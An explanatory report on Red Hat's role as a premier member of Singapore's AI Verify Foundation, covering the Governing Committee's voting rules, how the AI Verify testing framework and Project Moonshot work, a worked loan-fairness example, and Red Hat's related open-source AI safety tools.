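# Red Hat as a premier member of Singapore's AI Verify Foundation

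## What is the AI Verify Foundation, and what does a premier member do in it?

The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit company in Singapore that develops open-source tools for testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government body, launched the foundation in June 2023 and owns it. Organisations can join as general or premier members. Both can take part in the foundation's work, but only a premier member appoints a voting representative to the Governing Committee, which guides the foundation's strategy and its plan for what to build next. Red Hat, an American software company owned by IBM, was one of seven premier members at the launch and is one of nine now.

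IMDA promotes Singapore's technology industry and also regulates parts of it. Its 2024/25 annual report, *Architecting Singapore's Digital Future*, covers subsea cables, data centres, digital tools for small businesses, the film and television industry, scam calls and online safety rules. IMDA's chief executive, Lew Chuen Hong, is also the commissioner of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission.

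According to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), a copy of IMDA's launch release and fact sheets, IMDA built AI Verify before the foundation existed. AI Verify is a framework of 11 governance principles with a software toolkit that runs tests and produces reports. IMDA consulted companies including Google, Microsoft, the Singapore bank DBS and Amazon Web Services (AWS). In May 2022 it released an early version for an international pilot, and more than 50 companies showed interest, including IBM and Dell. IMDA did not name Red Hat at either stage, but it gave both lists only as examples. IMDA said it then brought in outsiders because the technology for testing AI was still immature and it needed expertise from industry and researchers to develop it.

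Red Hat's business is open-source software, which is published with its source code under a licence that lets anyone read, run, change and share it. The company was founded in 1993. According to MIT CSAIL's *Red Hat*, a profile on the website of MIT's computer science laboratory, it supplies other organisations with Linux (an open-source operating system), cloud and automation software, and related support and services. It also has two AI products, OpenShift AI and RHEL AI, which companies use to build and run their own models. SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat leads open-source project to automate AI governance* (2026) described Red Hat as an IBM subsidiary in August 2026, which is relevant here because IBM is also a premier member.

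### The launch and the members

Josephine Teo, then Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, announced the foundation on 7 June 2023 at a conference within Asia Tech x Singapore, an annual technology event. IMDA's press release, published by AAP as *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), lists seven "pioneering premier members": IMDA itself, Aicadium (an AI company owned by Temasek, Singapore's state investment company), Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce.

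IMDA also announced more than 60 general members, including Adobe, Meta and Singapore Airlines. The copy on Microsoft's site gives "more than 50". Sixty is probably the better figure because Osmond Chia (2023), in *Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA*, reported at least 60 members the day after the launch, and the foundation has since used 60 as its starting number.

The premier list has changed since then, though six of the original seven members remain. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists nine premier members: AWS, Dell, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro (a company that tests AI systems for other organisations) and Salesforce.

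The AI Verify Foundation presented AWS and Dell as "new premier members" at its first-anniversary event in 2024, by which point it had more than 120 members. AWS was not a founding member, although IMDA had consulted it while building AI Verify.

Resaro's arrival is harder to date. One of its technical partners spoke at the same anniversary event, but the foundation did not call Resaro a premier member in its account of the day. In a later undated post, Resaro describes itself as a "founding and premier member", and the foundation's executive director, Shameek Kundu, is quoted calling it a premier member. Resaro is a premier member, but "founding" does not fit IMDA's launch list. Dell, which was not one of the seven either, also called itself a founding member in 2025. Perhaps both companies mean only that they were involved early.

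Aicadium moved from premier to general membership. At the launch it said it was "proud to be a premier member", and the same sentence appears in AI Verify Foundation's *What Our General Members Say* without the word "premier". There seems to be no public announcement of when or why it changed tier. The move shows that a founding premier member can give up its seat, though Red Hat has kept its own.

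### How the committee votes

Under the AI Verify Foundation's published membership charter, each premier member appoints one representative to the Governing Committee, and those representatives elect a chair. The chair can add other people to the committee, and the committee can bring in observers and guests, but neither these people nor the foundation's staff can vote.

The committee's stated goal is to work by consensus. If a decision needs a vote, each premier member's representative has one vote. At least two-thirds of the representatives must be present for a meeting to make decisions, which then pass by majority. The committee can also vote electronically outside meetings, but a proposal then needs a majority of all the representatives, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If the committee cannot resolve a tie, the chair has a casting vote. Changing the charter requires the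 approval of two-thirds of all the premier members' representatives.

The table converts these fractions into numbers for the seven premier members in 2023 and the nine today. The calculation assumes that a majority at a meeting means a majority of the voting representatives present, and that only voting representatives count in an electronic vote.

| | Seven members (2023) | Nine members (2026) |
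|---|---|---|
| Representatives needed for a quorum | 5 | 6 |
| Votes needed at a meeting with a bare quorum | 3 | 4 |
| Votes needed when everyone attends | 4 | 5 |
| Votes needed in an electronic vote | 4 | 5 |
| Votes needed to amend the charter | 5 | 6 |
| IBM and Red Hat together | 2 of 7 (29%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |

The last row is there because the charter has no rule that treats a parent company and its subsidiary as one member. IBM and Red Hat each appoint a representative, so their corporate group has two votes, and no other group on the current list does. At a meeting with a bare quorum, those two votes would be half of the four needed to carry a decision. Blocking a change to the charter also takes four representatives, so IBM and Red Hat would need two allies, and the other seven members can reach a quorum without them. These vote counts are not evidence that the two companies vote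 together, and Red Hat's representative could disagree with IBM's.

IMDA has only one vote on the committee, like every other member. Seven of the nine premier members are American technology companies (counting Red Hat separately from IBM). Together they can form a quorum, win any vote and amend the charter, even if IMDA votes against them. This was already possible in 2023, when five of the seven premier members were American and five votes were enough to amend the charter.

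The committee's chair at the 2024 anniversary event was Ong Chen Hui, whom IMDA's 2024/25 annual report lists as one of its assistant chief executives. The premier members elect the chair, so this was presumably their choice, but it put an official of IMDA, the foundation's owner, in charge of the committee. The chair's casting vote is a limited advantage, because nine voters can tie only if somebody is absent or abstains, for example when six attend and split three against three.

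The committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise, although it can hold open meetings. Outsiders therefore cannot check how this works in practice, including how Red Hat has voted or whether the committee votes often.

The same goes for the name of Red Hat's representative. Guna Chellappan, general manager of Red Hat in Singapore, supplied the company's statement for IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, a collection of quotations from the launch. The collection lists Chellappan's job title but no committee role. Chellappan may well have been the representative, but the person who speaks to the press for a company isn't always the one who attends the meetings.

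The foundation does not publish a membership fee. Its charter leaves each member's benefits and responsibilities to a separate agreement with the foundation, which would presumably state any fee. Without access to Red Hat's agreement, it is impossible to tell whether the company pays for its membership or has promised staff time or code in return. The charter itself does not require premier members to contribute software.

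### What the votes can and cannot change

The committee is responsible for "providing guidance" on the foundation's strategic direction, contractual membership and product roadmap. For the roadmap, it is also responsible for "setting the direction". It promotes the foundation and its community, and can set up a Technical Committee and choose that committee's members and duties.

IMDA described the role more generously at the launch, saying in the fact sheet on Microsoft's site that premier members "will set strategic directions and development roadmap". The charter's more modest wording is the better guide because the charter contains the actual rules. On that reading, Red Hat has a real say in which testing tools the foundation works on next and an advisory role in most other matters. The committee's listed responsibilities do not include the foundation's budget, the hiring of its executive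 director or the choice of its company directors.

Premier members get no special rights over the software. All new code contributed to the foundation, and all code it publishes, is covered by the Apache License 2.0, a permissive open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell software built on the code. Contributors also sign a Developer Certificate of Origin, a short declaration that they have the right to submit the code. Non-members can contribute on the same licence terms, and a member that builds something with the foundation's code owns the result. A company doesn't need a seat on the committee to use AI Verify or add a test to it.

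The bigger limit on the committee is that its members do not own the company. AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* describes the foundation as a "wholly owned subsidiary" of IMDA. It is a company limited by guarantee, a legal form that many non-profits use. Instead of shareholders, such a company has legal members, who promise to pay a set amount if it winds up and have powers like those of shareholders, such as voting at general meetings.

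Red Hat's premier membership is in effect a contractual package that includes a committee seat. Under a footnote to the charter, premier and general members "are not constitutional members" of the foundation, and they have none of the rights that Singapore's Companies Act 1967 gives a company's members.

The power to amend the charter is therefore weaker than it looks. Six representatives could rewrite the voting rules or give the committee more responsibilities, but the charter is separate from the company's constitution, which gives premier members no rights. If IMDA, as owner, wanted to replace the foundation's directors or close the foundation, the charter would give the committee no way to stop it.

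One of the foundation's stated aims is to create a "neutral platform" for working together on AI testing and governance. The platform does seem neutral among the companies. Google, Microsoft and the much smaller Resaro have one vote each, and the licence gives them all the same rights to the shared code. Any of them may build the code into a closed product, but none can take back the rights that others already have in the published version. A company that falls out with the others can copy that version and continue developing it elsewhere. The double vote of IBM and Red Hat makes the platform slightly less neutral.

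The claim is much weaker if "neutral" means independent of the Singapore government. A government body created the foundation, owns it, sits on its committee and supplied the committee's chair in 2024. Teo was open about this involvement at the launch: "We are a full participant of the AI revolution." However, IMDA also said then that Singapore had no current plans for general AI regulation, so companies were not helping to write tests that would soon be required by law. IMDA also accepted a committee on which the companies can outvote it.

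Only a serious disagreement between the companies and IMDA would show how much influence those votes give the companies. No such dispute seems to have become public, but the meetings are confidential, so one could have stayed private.

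## How does the AI Verify testing framework work?

The AI Verify framework is a long checklist of good practice for building and running an AI system, grouped under the 11 principles. Companies install the toolkit on their own computers to fill in the checklist and test their models. They can do this without outside help, and they decide for themselves whether the results are good enough, because AI Verify has no pass mark.

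### From the pilot to the current version

The basic design goes back to *Developing MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021), a paper from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). An MVP, or minimum viable product, is an early version with just enough features to try out. In this design, each principle has a definition, a set of testable criteria, a process for checking each criterion, and a metric.

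IMDA and the PDPC released the pilot version on 25 May 2022. In IMDA's *Annex A*, a collection of company statements from the launch, the head of NCS, an IT company, said the company had tried an alpha version on a transport project that April.

The pilot was also incomplete. *AI Verify*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists no way to assess three of the 11 principles (security, data governance, and inclusive growth), so companies could check only eight. All 11 had checks by the time IMDA published the code on GitHub on 7 June 2023.

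The latest major revision, released on 29 May 2025, extended the framework to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The foundation uses "traditional AI" for models that classify things or predict numbers, such as a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan.

### The 11 principles

The framework consists of process checks and technical tests. A process check is a question about how a company built or runs its system. The company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and should support a "yes" with a document, such as a policy or a risk assessment. A technical test uses software to test the model and its data. Every principle has process checks, but only four also have technical tests.

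The 2023 figures in the table come from AI Verify Foundation's *Summary Report* (2023), a sample report about an invented company. The 2025 figures are counts of the numbered items in IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* (2025).

| Principle | What it means | Process checks, 2023 | Process checks, 2025 | Technical tests, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
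| Transparency | People affected by the system get suitable information about it | 8 | 13 | None |
| Explainability | People can find out which factors led to a decision | 1 | 1 | Traditional AI |
| Repeatability / reproducibility | The system behaves consistently, and an outsider can get the same results | 15 | 12 | None |
| Safety | The system does not harm people | 9 | 16 | Generative AI |
| Security | Intruders cannot access, change or disrupt the system | 14 | 14 | None |
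| Robustness | The system still works under attack or with unexpected input | 7 | 9 | Both |
| Fairness | The system does not discriminate inappropriately | 10 | 9 | Both |
| Data governance | The company knows where its data came from and keeps it in good order | 4 | 6 | None |
| Accountability | Somebody in the company is answerable for the system | 8 | 16 | None |
| Human agency and oversight | People can supervise the system and override it | 8 | 9 | None |
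| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits people and the planet | 1 | 2 | None |
| Total | | 85 | 107 | Five tests |

AI Verify mostly examines how a company works, but it also includes a few technical tests of the company's model. In 2023 these tests covered only explainability, robustness and fairness, and only for traditional AI.

### From a principle to a report

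The sample report shows how this works in practice. Its invented company, ABC Company, has a model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. One of its process checks goes through these steps:

1. The principle is explainability.
2. One criterion under this principle is that the company prefers models that can explain their decisions or are easy to interpret. (The 2025 version uses the word "outcome" instead of "criterion".)
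3. The process is what the company should do about it. If it chooses a model that is harder to explain, it should write down its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs.
4. The evidence is the internal document that contains those reasons.
5. The report gives the company's answer, with standard advice if the answer is "no".

ABC Company answered "no", so its report includes a warning that the company may be unable to tell people how the model reaches its recommendations, and advice to document why it took that risk. Across all 85 checks, ABC Company answered "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24.

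A "yes" means the company has documentary evidence, but the work it documents may still be poor. A company could write a thorough risk assessment and still release a bad model. An outside auditor might notice this by reading the document, but the count of "yes" answers would be the same.

### What the technical tests do

The toolkit tests a model as a black box, feeding it data and examining its predictions without looking at its inner workings. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide*, the user supplies the model, a test dataset and the correct answers, known as the "ground truth". The user may also need a background dataset that represents the wider population.

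The toolkit supports models that classify data into two or more categories or predict a number. The data can be tables or images. Supported models are built with one of five widely used libraries: scikit-learn, TensorFlow, XGBoost, LightGBM or PyTorch.

The explainability test estimates how much each feature of the data, such as income or age, contributes to the model's predictions. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists three methods. One calculates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the credit for a prediction among the features. The other two track how the model's predictions change as one feature changes.

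In ABC Company's report, gender and race are among the eight features that affect the model's predictions. The accompanying advice covers only how much of this information the company should disclose. It leaves the question of whether a lender should use race at all to the company and the law.

The robustness test compares the model's accuracy on the original data with its accuracy on altered data. For tabular data, an algorithm searches for altered inputs that change the model's answers. For images, the toolkit applies corruptions such as blur. The accuracy of ABC Company's model fell from 50% to 26%. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would score about 50%. The report describes the drop as large and suggests adding noise to the training data.

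The fairness test compares the model's errors across groups, such as men and women. The user chooses which groups to compare and which kind of error matters most.

Other people can add to these tests through plug-ins. AI Verify Foundation's *Extensibility* describes four components: algorithms that run tests, input blocks that collect information from the user, widgets that display results, and templates that lay out reports. A hospital group could, for example, add its own test for medical images and a report template for its regulator.

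### A worked example of fairness

It matters a great deal which type of error is measured. Suppose a model decides on loans for two groups of 100 applicants, and in each group 50 would repay and 50 would default. In group A it wrongly rejects 10 people and wrongly approves 10. In group B it wrongly rejects 20 and wrongly approves nobody.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 40 | 30 |
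| Would repay, rejected | 10 | 20 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 0 |
| Would default, rejected | 40 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Share of good applicants rejected (false negative rate) | 20% | 40% |
| Share of bad applicants approved (false positive rate) | 20% | 0% |
| Share of rejections that were wrong (false omission rate) | 20% | 29% |
| Share of all applicants approved | 50% | 30% |

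Ong Chen Hui, the IMDA official who chaired the Governing Committee in 2024, has described fairness in terms of accuracy, saying that "the accuracy for one demographic should be similar to the accuracy for another". The quote appears in *Why Singapore’s approach to ethical AI embraces open source*, a GovInsider article written by Red Hat.

By that standard the loan model is fair, since it is right about 80% of people in both groups. But someone who would repay is twice as likely to be turned down in group B. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because it counts wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals equally. Group B has more wrongful rejections but no bad loans, so its accuracy is the same. That is good for the lender but doesn't help the 20 people who should have got a loan.

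Ong was giving journalists a short explanation, and also said that regulators in different countries may see fairness differently. Similar accuracy across groups is a reasonable first check, since it would catch a model that works much worse for one group. But it isn't enough for decisions like loans, where one kind of mistake hurts the applicant and the other hurts the lender.

The toolkit itself doesn't rely on equal accuracy. None of the fairness metrics it lists for yes-or-no models compares overall accuracy, although the framework's metrics for models that predict numbers, which compare the average size of the errors, come close to Ong's description. The AI Verify Foundation notes in its guide to these metrics that researchers have proposed more than 20, and that no model can satisfy them all at once. It therefore provides a "fairness tree", a short series of questions that leads the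 user to a metric:

- Does fairness in this case mean equal representation, avoiding wrong predictions or making correct ones?
- Whose treatment matters more, that of qualified or unqualified people?
- Does the final decision depend heavily on the model?

The last question determines whether the toolkit measures errors as a share of people's true outcomes or as a share of the model's predictions. In the loan example, the model rejected 20 of group B's 50 good applicants, or 40%, which is 20 percentage points worse than in group A. Those same 20 people make up only 29% of group B's 70 rejections, about nine points worse than in group A. A lender that wanted to look fair would prefer the second figure. The user must document the reasons for these choices, so an auditor could at least challenge them.

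The guide also swaps the definitions of the false negative and false positive rates. Anyone who calculated the false negative rate from the guide's wording would get 0% for group B instead of 40%, and would conclude that the model favoured group B. The guide doesn't show how the software calculates the rates, so the mistake may be only in the documentation.

### Veritas

Lending is also the kind of problem Veritas was designed for. Veritas is an open-source toolkit from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, for testing traditional AI in finance. The foundation integrated it into AI Verify in April 2025 so that financial firms could run AI Verify's general checks and MAS's financial ones in the same place.

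Veritas adds its own process checklists, more explainability charts and tests of the trade-off between fairness and performance. AI Verify Foundation's *Introduction* to the current toolkit says these tests cover different thresholds, such as the score an applicant needs to get a loan. In the example above, the lender could lower that score and see how many more good applicants in group B it would approve and how many bad loans it would make. The lender would still have to decide how many bad loans to accept.

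The integration also made the software easier to install. At the launch event, a Resaro product manager showed that set-up time had fallen from 15 minutes to less than two, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Veritas, AI Verify, and Beyond*.

### Singapore Airlines' test

Singapore Airlines was one of the first companies to try AI Verify, before the 2022 pilot. AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success* describes the airline's test of Joey, a chatbot that answers staff questions about human resources. Joey used a language-processing model to find and rank the documents most relevant to a question.

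The toolkit didn't support that kind of model, so the airline used the framework and its process checks where it could. This took a lot of time because staff had to learn how the framework was organised, work out how its principles applied to Joey and document their findings.

The airline then changed its development process to check the relevant principles at different stages. It improved its model card, a document that describes a model and its limits, and added a visual aid to show how well a model could be explained. It also continued training its staff in responsible AI.

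The case study gives no test scores, mentions no fault in Joey, and provides no evidence that Joey became fairer or more accurate. It is decent evidence that the checklist can change how a company works, though it comes from the foundation's own collection of user stories.

### The extension to generative AI

Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce text, became popular after the pilot began. The original toolkit could not test them, as the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states. The toolkit's technical tests still cover only traditional AI, and the foundation has a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, for applications built on LLMs.

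The framework now covers both traditional and generative AI. Of the 112 items in the 2025 version, 94 apply to both, eight only to traditional AI and 10 only to generative AI. The items specific to generative AI include labelling AI-made content, looking for personal information in a system's output and checking that further training has not weakened the system's safety controls.

Three of the five technical tests apply to generative AI. For safety and fairness, the company runs benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and does red teaming (deliberately trying to make the system misbehave). For robustness, it can add typing errors or swap in synonyms to see whether the answers get worse.

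Companies can record their generative AI process checks in a separate software tool, which produces a summary report. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* also lists other frameworks that the foundation has matched with its own, including the US standards agency NIST's AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The matching should save some work for companies that have to follow several frameworks.

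### Who decides whether a system is good enough?

The company using AI Verify decides whether its test results are acceptable. In its 2023 primer, the foundation wrote that AI Verify "does not define ethical standards (i.e. no pass or fail)". The summary page of ABC Company's report records all three technical tests as "successfully run", even though one found that the model's accuracy had roughly halved. The report recommends no further action if ABC Company considers a fairness gap negligible.

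IMDA left thresholds out of the pilot because AI and the methods for testing it were changing too quickly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. IMDA planned to collect results from users and add thresholds for particular uses later. The 2025 version still has no general pass mark. For generative AI, for instance, the company identifies who should decide whether its scores are acceptable.

This is defensible, since an error rate that is acceptable for film recommendations would be far too high for medical diagnoses. But it means a customer learns very little from the phrase "tested with AI Verify" unless they can read the report.

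Self-assessment makes this worse because a company can choose the test data, pick the fairness metric and answer the process checks without anyone else looking at the evidence. IMDA designed the toolkit this way partly so that companies could keep their models and data on their own systems, and many would probably refuse to use it otherwise. The foundation also intends AI Verify for outside auditors, but independent testing is optional. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify users* includes a later case in which Resaro tested an LLM-based search assistant for Singapore Airlines.

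Using AI Verify is also voluntary. In the GovInsider article, Ong essentially said that the science of testing has to develop alongside regulation, and that IMDA was working on it. That is a fair reason not to make immature tests compulsory. However, companies can keep poor results to themselves, so the reports outsiders see probably show better results than average.

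## Why did Red Hat join, and what has it contributed?

Red Hat said it joined the foundation to encourage open-source tools for testing AI. It also says it worked with IMDA to make AI Verify open source, which may be its main contribution. There is no public evidence that Red Hat has written code for AI Verify or Project Moonshot, and it has not announced any connection between either project and its own AI safety tools.

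### What Red Hat said at the launch

Guna Chellappan, Red Hat's general manager in Singapore, gave the company's reason in the statements IMDA collected for the launch. Chellappan said that AI would inevitably change how people live and work, and that Red Hat could encourage open-source and community-driven technology to help spread testing frameworks that were transparent, developed responsibly and "trusted by the community we live in". Chellappan did not mention any test, product or staff time that Red Hat would provide.

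Two other members were more specific. IBM said it supported AI Verify in its own AI governance platform, and Aicadium said it was committed to developing technical audits and a lab for third-party testing. Google and Microsoft mostly praised the project, Google for promoting transparency and accountability and Microsoft for giving organisations practical tools. Salesforce came closest to Red Hat's argument, saying that open source would create "a level playing field" and let companies share resources and lessons.

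These were short statements for the press, so a missing detail may not mean much. But Red Hat was more specific when it joined the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. It said it would make products including OpenShift and OpenShift AI available to the other members.

Red Hat's reason for joining also suits its business, because governments and companies that choose open source are potential customers. Red Hat makes much the same argument to other governments. Horton (2025), in *UK government should embrace open source for AI*, reported that Jonny Williams, Red Hat's chief digital adviser for the UK public sector, wanted the government to choose open platforms over proprietary "black box" systems. This doesn't prove that Red Hat joined the foundation to win customers. It could believe in open source and also profit from it, and its statement in Singapore would probably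 have read the same whether or not customers were the motive.

### Helping to open-source AI Verify

The best evidence of practical help is the GovInsider article, which Red Hat wrote itself. In it, Chellappan said that IMDA had begun working with Red Hat "last year" on open-sourcing AI Verify, that the two had only just started working with open-source communities, and that Red Hat would help IMDA organise the projects.

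The article is undated, but Red Hat probably published it in late 2023 or early 2024. It mentions Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, and puts the foundation's membership at more than 90, between the 60 at the launch and the 120 at the first anniversary. "Last year" could therefore mean 2022 or 2023, but 2022 seems more likely because IMDA published the code in June 2023 and would have needed time to prepare it.

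Red Hat has decades of experience in organising open-source projects, including choosing licences, deciding who approves changes and helping newcomers make their first contribution. IMDA wanted the company's help in reaching the open-source community. Red Hat may have advised on the foundation's licence or its rules for contributors, but the article doesn't go into that much detail. It is Red Hat's account of its own work, though it quotes IMDA's Ong Chen Hui at length, so the partnership is probably real.

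### The case for open testing tools

Most of the article's arguments for open source come from Ong. She said it would be "ironic" to ask people to trust a toolkit that promotes transparency if it were not transparent itself.

Because AI Verify's code is open, any programmer can read it to check whether the software swaps the false negative and false positive rates, as its fairness guide does, and submit a correction if it does. If the code were closed, users would have to ask the foundation.

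LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's body for open-source AI, argues more broadly that open tools let experts around the world look for biases and check safety claims, so no single company dictates what counts as fair. This is true only if experts actually look, and it applies only to the tool, because a company can keep its model, test data and report private. An outsider could confirm that AI Verify calculates fairness correctly without knowing whether a particular lender is fair.

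Ong also argued that open source lets outsiders add tests for their own sector. She compared tests to seat belts, which suit most cars, although racing cars need harnesses. Banks and hospitals likewise need different tests, which they can add to AI Verify as plug-ins.

Project Moonshot lets users do this with fairly little programming. According to AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-moonshot*, the user writes a set of prompts, with correct answers where they exist, and combines them with a metric to make a "recipe". An optional scale converts the score into a grade from A to E. Moonshot already has tests for the Tamil language and for medicine.

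Many closed programs accept plug-ins, but the open licence also lets a hospital change the main program, or keep using its test if the foundation stops maintaining the toolkit. The clearest example of a sector adding its own tests to AI Verify is Veritas, which came from Singapore's central bank. Veritas is good evidence that the design can accommodate another organisation's tests, but weaker evidence that private companies will contribute theirs.

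Ong drew on her background in cybersecurity for her last argument. She said that many security tools are open source and that their communities update them as new threats appear.

The comparison is reasonable, but security teams have a stronger incentive to maintain their tools than AI Verify's users do. Security teams use their tools constantly and face many of the same attackers, so a company that fixes a shared tool also protects itself. AI Verify is voluntary, and a company might run it only once, before releasing a product.

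Even widely used open-source software often needs paid work. In May 2026, IBM and Red Hat committed $5 billion to Project Lightwell, which looks for and fixes vulnerabilities in open-source software. They probably would not need to spend that much if volunteers were already keeping the software secure.

### Memorised answers and missing contributors

One objection to open tests is that developers can train their models on them. LLMs learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where the foundation publishes Moonshot's questions and many of the answers. A model could therefore learn the answers even if its developer didn't intend to cheat.

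Suppose a model would normally answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If it has memorised the answers to 50 of them, it should score about 85, because it would get those 50 right and 70% of the other 50. But it would be no better at answering new questions. A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model may have no way of knowing this has happened.

The problem is serious for Moonshot's standard benchmarks, which include public tests such as Google's BIG-bench. It matters much less for the original AI Verify toolkit, which has no fixed questions because users supply their own test data. Moonshot's users can also write private tests, or use its red-teaming tools to generate new prompts.

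Another option is to publish only some of the questions. According to AI Verify Foundation's *moonshot-data*, Moonshot includes the demo set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. If a benchmark's full question set stays private, developers can't train on it, but outsiders can't inspect it either. The best compromise is probably open software with some hidden questions.

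The other objection is that outsiders may not contribute to open code. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, counted 250 proposed changes to Moonshot's main code by November 2024 in its *GitHub / aiverify-foundation / moonshot issue stats*. Accounts with "imda" in their names made at least 234 of them, and an automated account made eight. At most eight, or about 3%, came from anybody else. One of the project's maintainers made two of those eight, so the outside share may be even smaller.

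Moonshot had launched only six months earlier, and these figures leave out the separate repository for its test data, where outsiders might be more likely to contribute. Outsiders also seem to have been more active in reporting problems and requesting features, since accounts without "imda" in their names opened at least 17 of the 30 reports and requests. Still, IMDA was doing nearly all the work on the main program.

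By February 2026, users had made 59 forks (copies) of the code repository on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Moonshot*. Developers usually make a fork before proposing a change, but many people who make a fork never propose one.

These figures are relevant because Red Hat had said it would help IMDA organise its open-source projects. The results don't look encouraging, at least for Moonshot. However, Chellappan was talking about AI Verify, and it isn't clear whether Red Hat's help ever extended to Moonshot.

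### The record of Red Hat's contributions

None of the account names Ecosyste.ms lists for Moonshot suggests a link to Red Hat, but this is weak evidence because usernames rarely reveal an employer. The list also excludes the original AI Verify toolkit, where any code from Red Hat's work on open-sourcing would be more likely to appear.

The AI Verify Foundation thanks seven design partners and contributors for Moonshot's launch: Thomson Medical, GovTech Singapore, DataRobot, Singtel, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Damo Academy and MLCommons. The list does not include Red Hat, but it also leaves out IBM, which called itself a "design partner and contributor" in a statement published by The Edge Singapore. The list therefore seems incomplete, and Red Hat could have helped without appearing on it.

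Red Hat has stayed in contact with IMDA. According to IMDA's *Technical Sharing Session with Red Hat* (2025), the agency scheduled an event at Red Hat's Singapore office for 19 June 2025, with Red Hat's chief technology officer for AI and two of its engineers as speakers. The topics all concerned running LLMs efficiently, such as compressing a model to fit on cheaper hardware, and the agenda did not include AI Verify.

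Red Hat may also have influenced the foundation through its vote on the Governing Committee, but the committee's meetings are confidential. Its best-supported contribution is therefore its work on open-sourcing AI Verify, and the evidence for that is Red Hat's own article.

### Red Hat's own safety tools

Most of Red Hat's visible work on AI testing has been outside the foundation. It is the largest contributor to TrustyAI, an open-source project with tools for explaining, testing and monitoring AI models. According to Red Hat, TrustyAI began in 2019 as part of Kogito, a business automation project, because users in industries such as finance and healthcare wanted these tools. It became independent of Kogito in 2021, two years before Red Hat joined the foundation.

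Like AI Verify, TrustyAI can show which features led to a model's decision and compare how the model treats different groups. The main difference is that AI Verify reports on a model at one point in time, while TrustyAI can keep monitoring a model after a company puts it into use. For instance, it can detect "drift", when new customers no longer resemble the people in the training data.

Red Hat gives the example of an insurer that tracks how often its model accepts claims from different racial groups. The same check would be useful for the loan model from the earlier example, which approved 50% of applicants in one group and 30% in the other. With 100 applicants in each group, that gap is statistically significant, so TrustyAI should flag it.

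TrustyAI also covers LLMs. Its evaluation service builds on a popular open-source test library from EleutherAI, a research group, and its guardrails filter a model's inputs and outputs. There is no sign that Red Hat offered any of TrustyAI's code to AI Verify as a plug-in, though it could have.

In December 2025 Red Hat bought Chatterbox Labs, which had worked on AI since 2011. Red Hat said Chatterbox's software for predictive models tests robustness, fairness and explainability, the same three areas as AI Verify's original technical tests. Chatterbox also had a product that measures LLM risks. Chatterbox co-founder Stuart Battersby said the sale would bring the company's safety metrics to the open-source community. That fits Red Hat's stated reason for joining the foundation, but Red Hat did not mention AI Verify when it announced the purchase.

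Battersby now works on asago, short for AI Safety and Governance Orchestration, an open-source project that Red Hat announced on 4 August 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported. Red Hat plans for the software to work in four stages:

1. It reads a company's AI policies and matches them to known risks.
2. It creates and runs tests for those risks, tailored to how the company will use the system.
3. It recommends fixes for the problems it finds, such as guardrails.
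4. It turns the fixes into settings that engineers can deploy.

At each stage, asago would keep a record linking the fix to the policy behind it, so an auditor could see why a company had blocked a certain kind of prompt. AI Verify's process checks cover similar topics, but staff answer them and find the supporting documents by hand. The checks would be a sensible source of requirements for asago.

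Red Hat's launch announcement cites NIST's AI risk framework, the EU AI Act and a list of common LLM security risks from OWASP, a software security group, but not AI Verify. This may simply reflect where the project started. In Red Hat's *Introducing asago*, Battersby and a colleague wrote that the launch partners came from the US, UK and Europe, and asked for collaborators from other regions. IBM and Microsoft are also partners, so three of the foundation's nine premier members are now building a governance tool outside it.

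AI Verify has one indirect connection to asago, through NIST's framework. The foundation has matched its framework with NIST's, and asago will match company policies with NIST's too. A company could use NIST's framework to work out which AI Verify checks correspond to which risks in asago, but it would have to do the matching itself.

Someone may already have built a more direct link, since engineers often connect open-source tools without announcing it. Both asago and AI Verify use the Apache License 2.0, so nobody would need permission from Red Hat or the foundation.

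## What has the foundation produced since 2023?

Since 2023 the foundation has mostly worked on testing applications built on LLMs, such as chatbots. It develops Project Moonshot, runs trials in which outside firms test real applications, and has started to accredit those firms. IMDA has written two accompanying guides, called starter kits. Companies have tested at least 30 applications through the trials, but there is little public evidence that those applications became safer.

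| Product | Date | Who issued it | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Moonshot | May 2024 | IMDA launched it and the foundation develops it | Software for testing LLMs and applications |
| Global AI Assurance Pilot | February to May 2025 | Both | A trial that paired companies with testing firms |
| Global AI Assurance Sandbox | July 2025 | Both | The pilot's continuing successor |
| Starter Kit for LLM applications | Draft May 2025, version 1.0 January 2026 | IMDA | A testing guide |
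| AI Tester Accreditation Programme | Announced May 2026, first firms October 2026 | The foundation | Recognition for testing firms |
| Starter Kit for AI agents | October 2026 | IMDA | A testing guide |

### From models to applications

The foundation's early work on LLMs was about the models themselves. In 2023 it drafted a catalogue of existing tests. According to its *Resource Library*, the catalogue recommends a minimum set for developers to run before they release a model.

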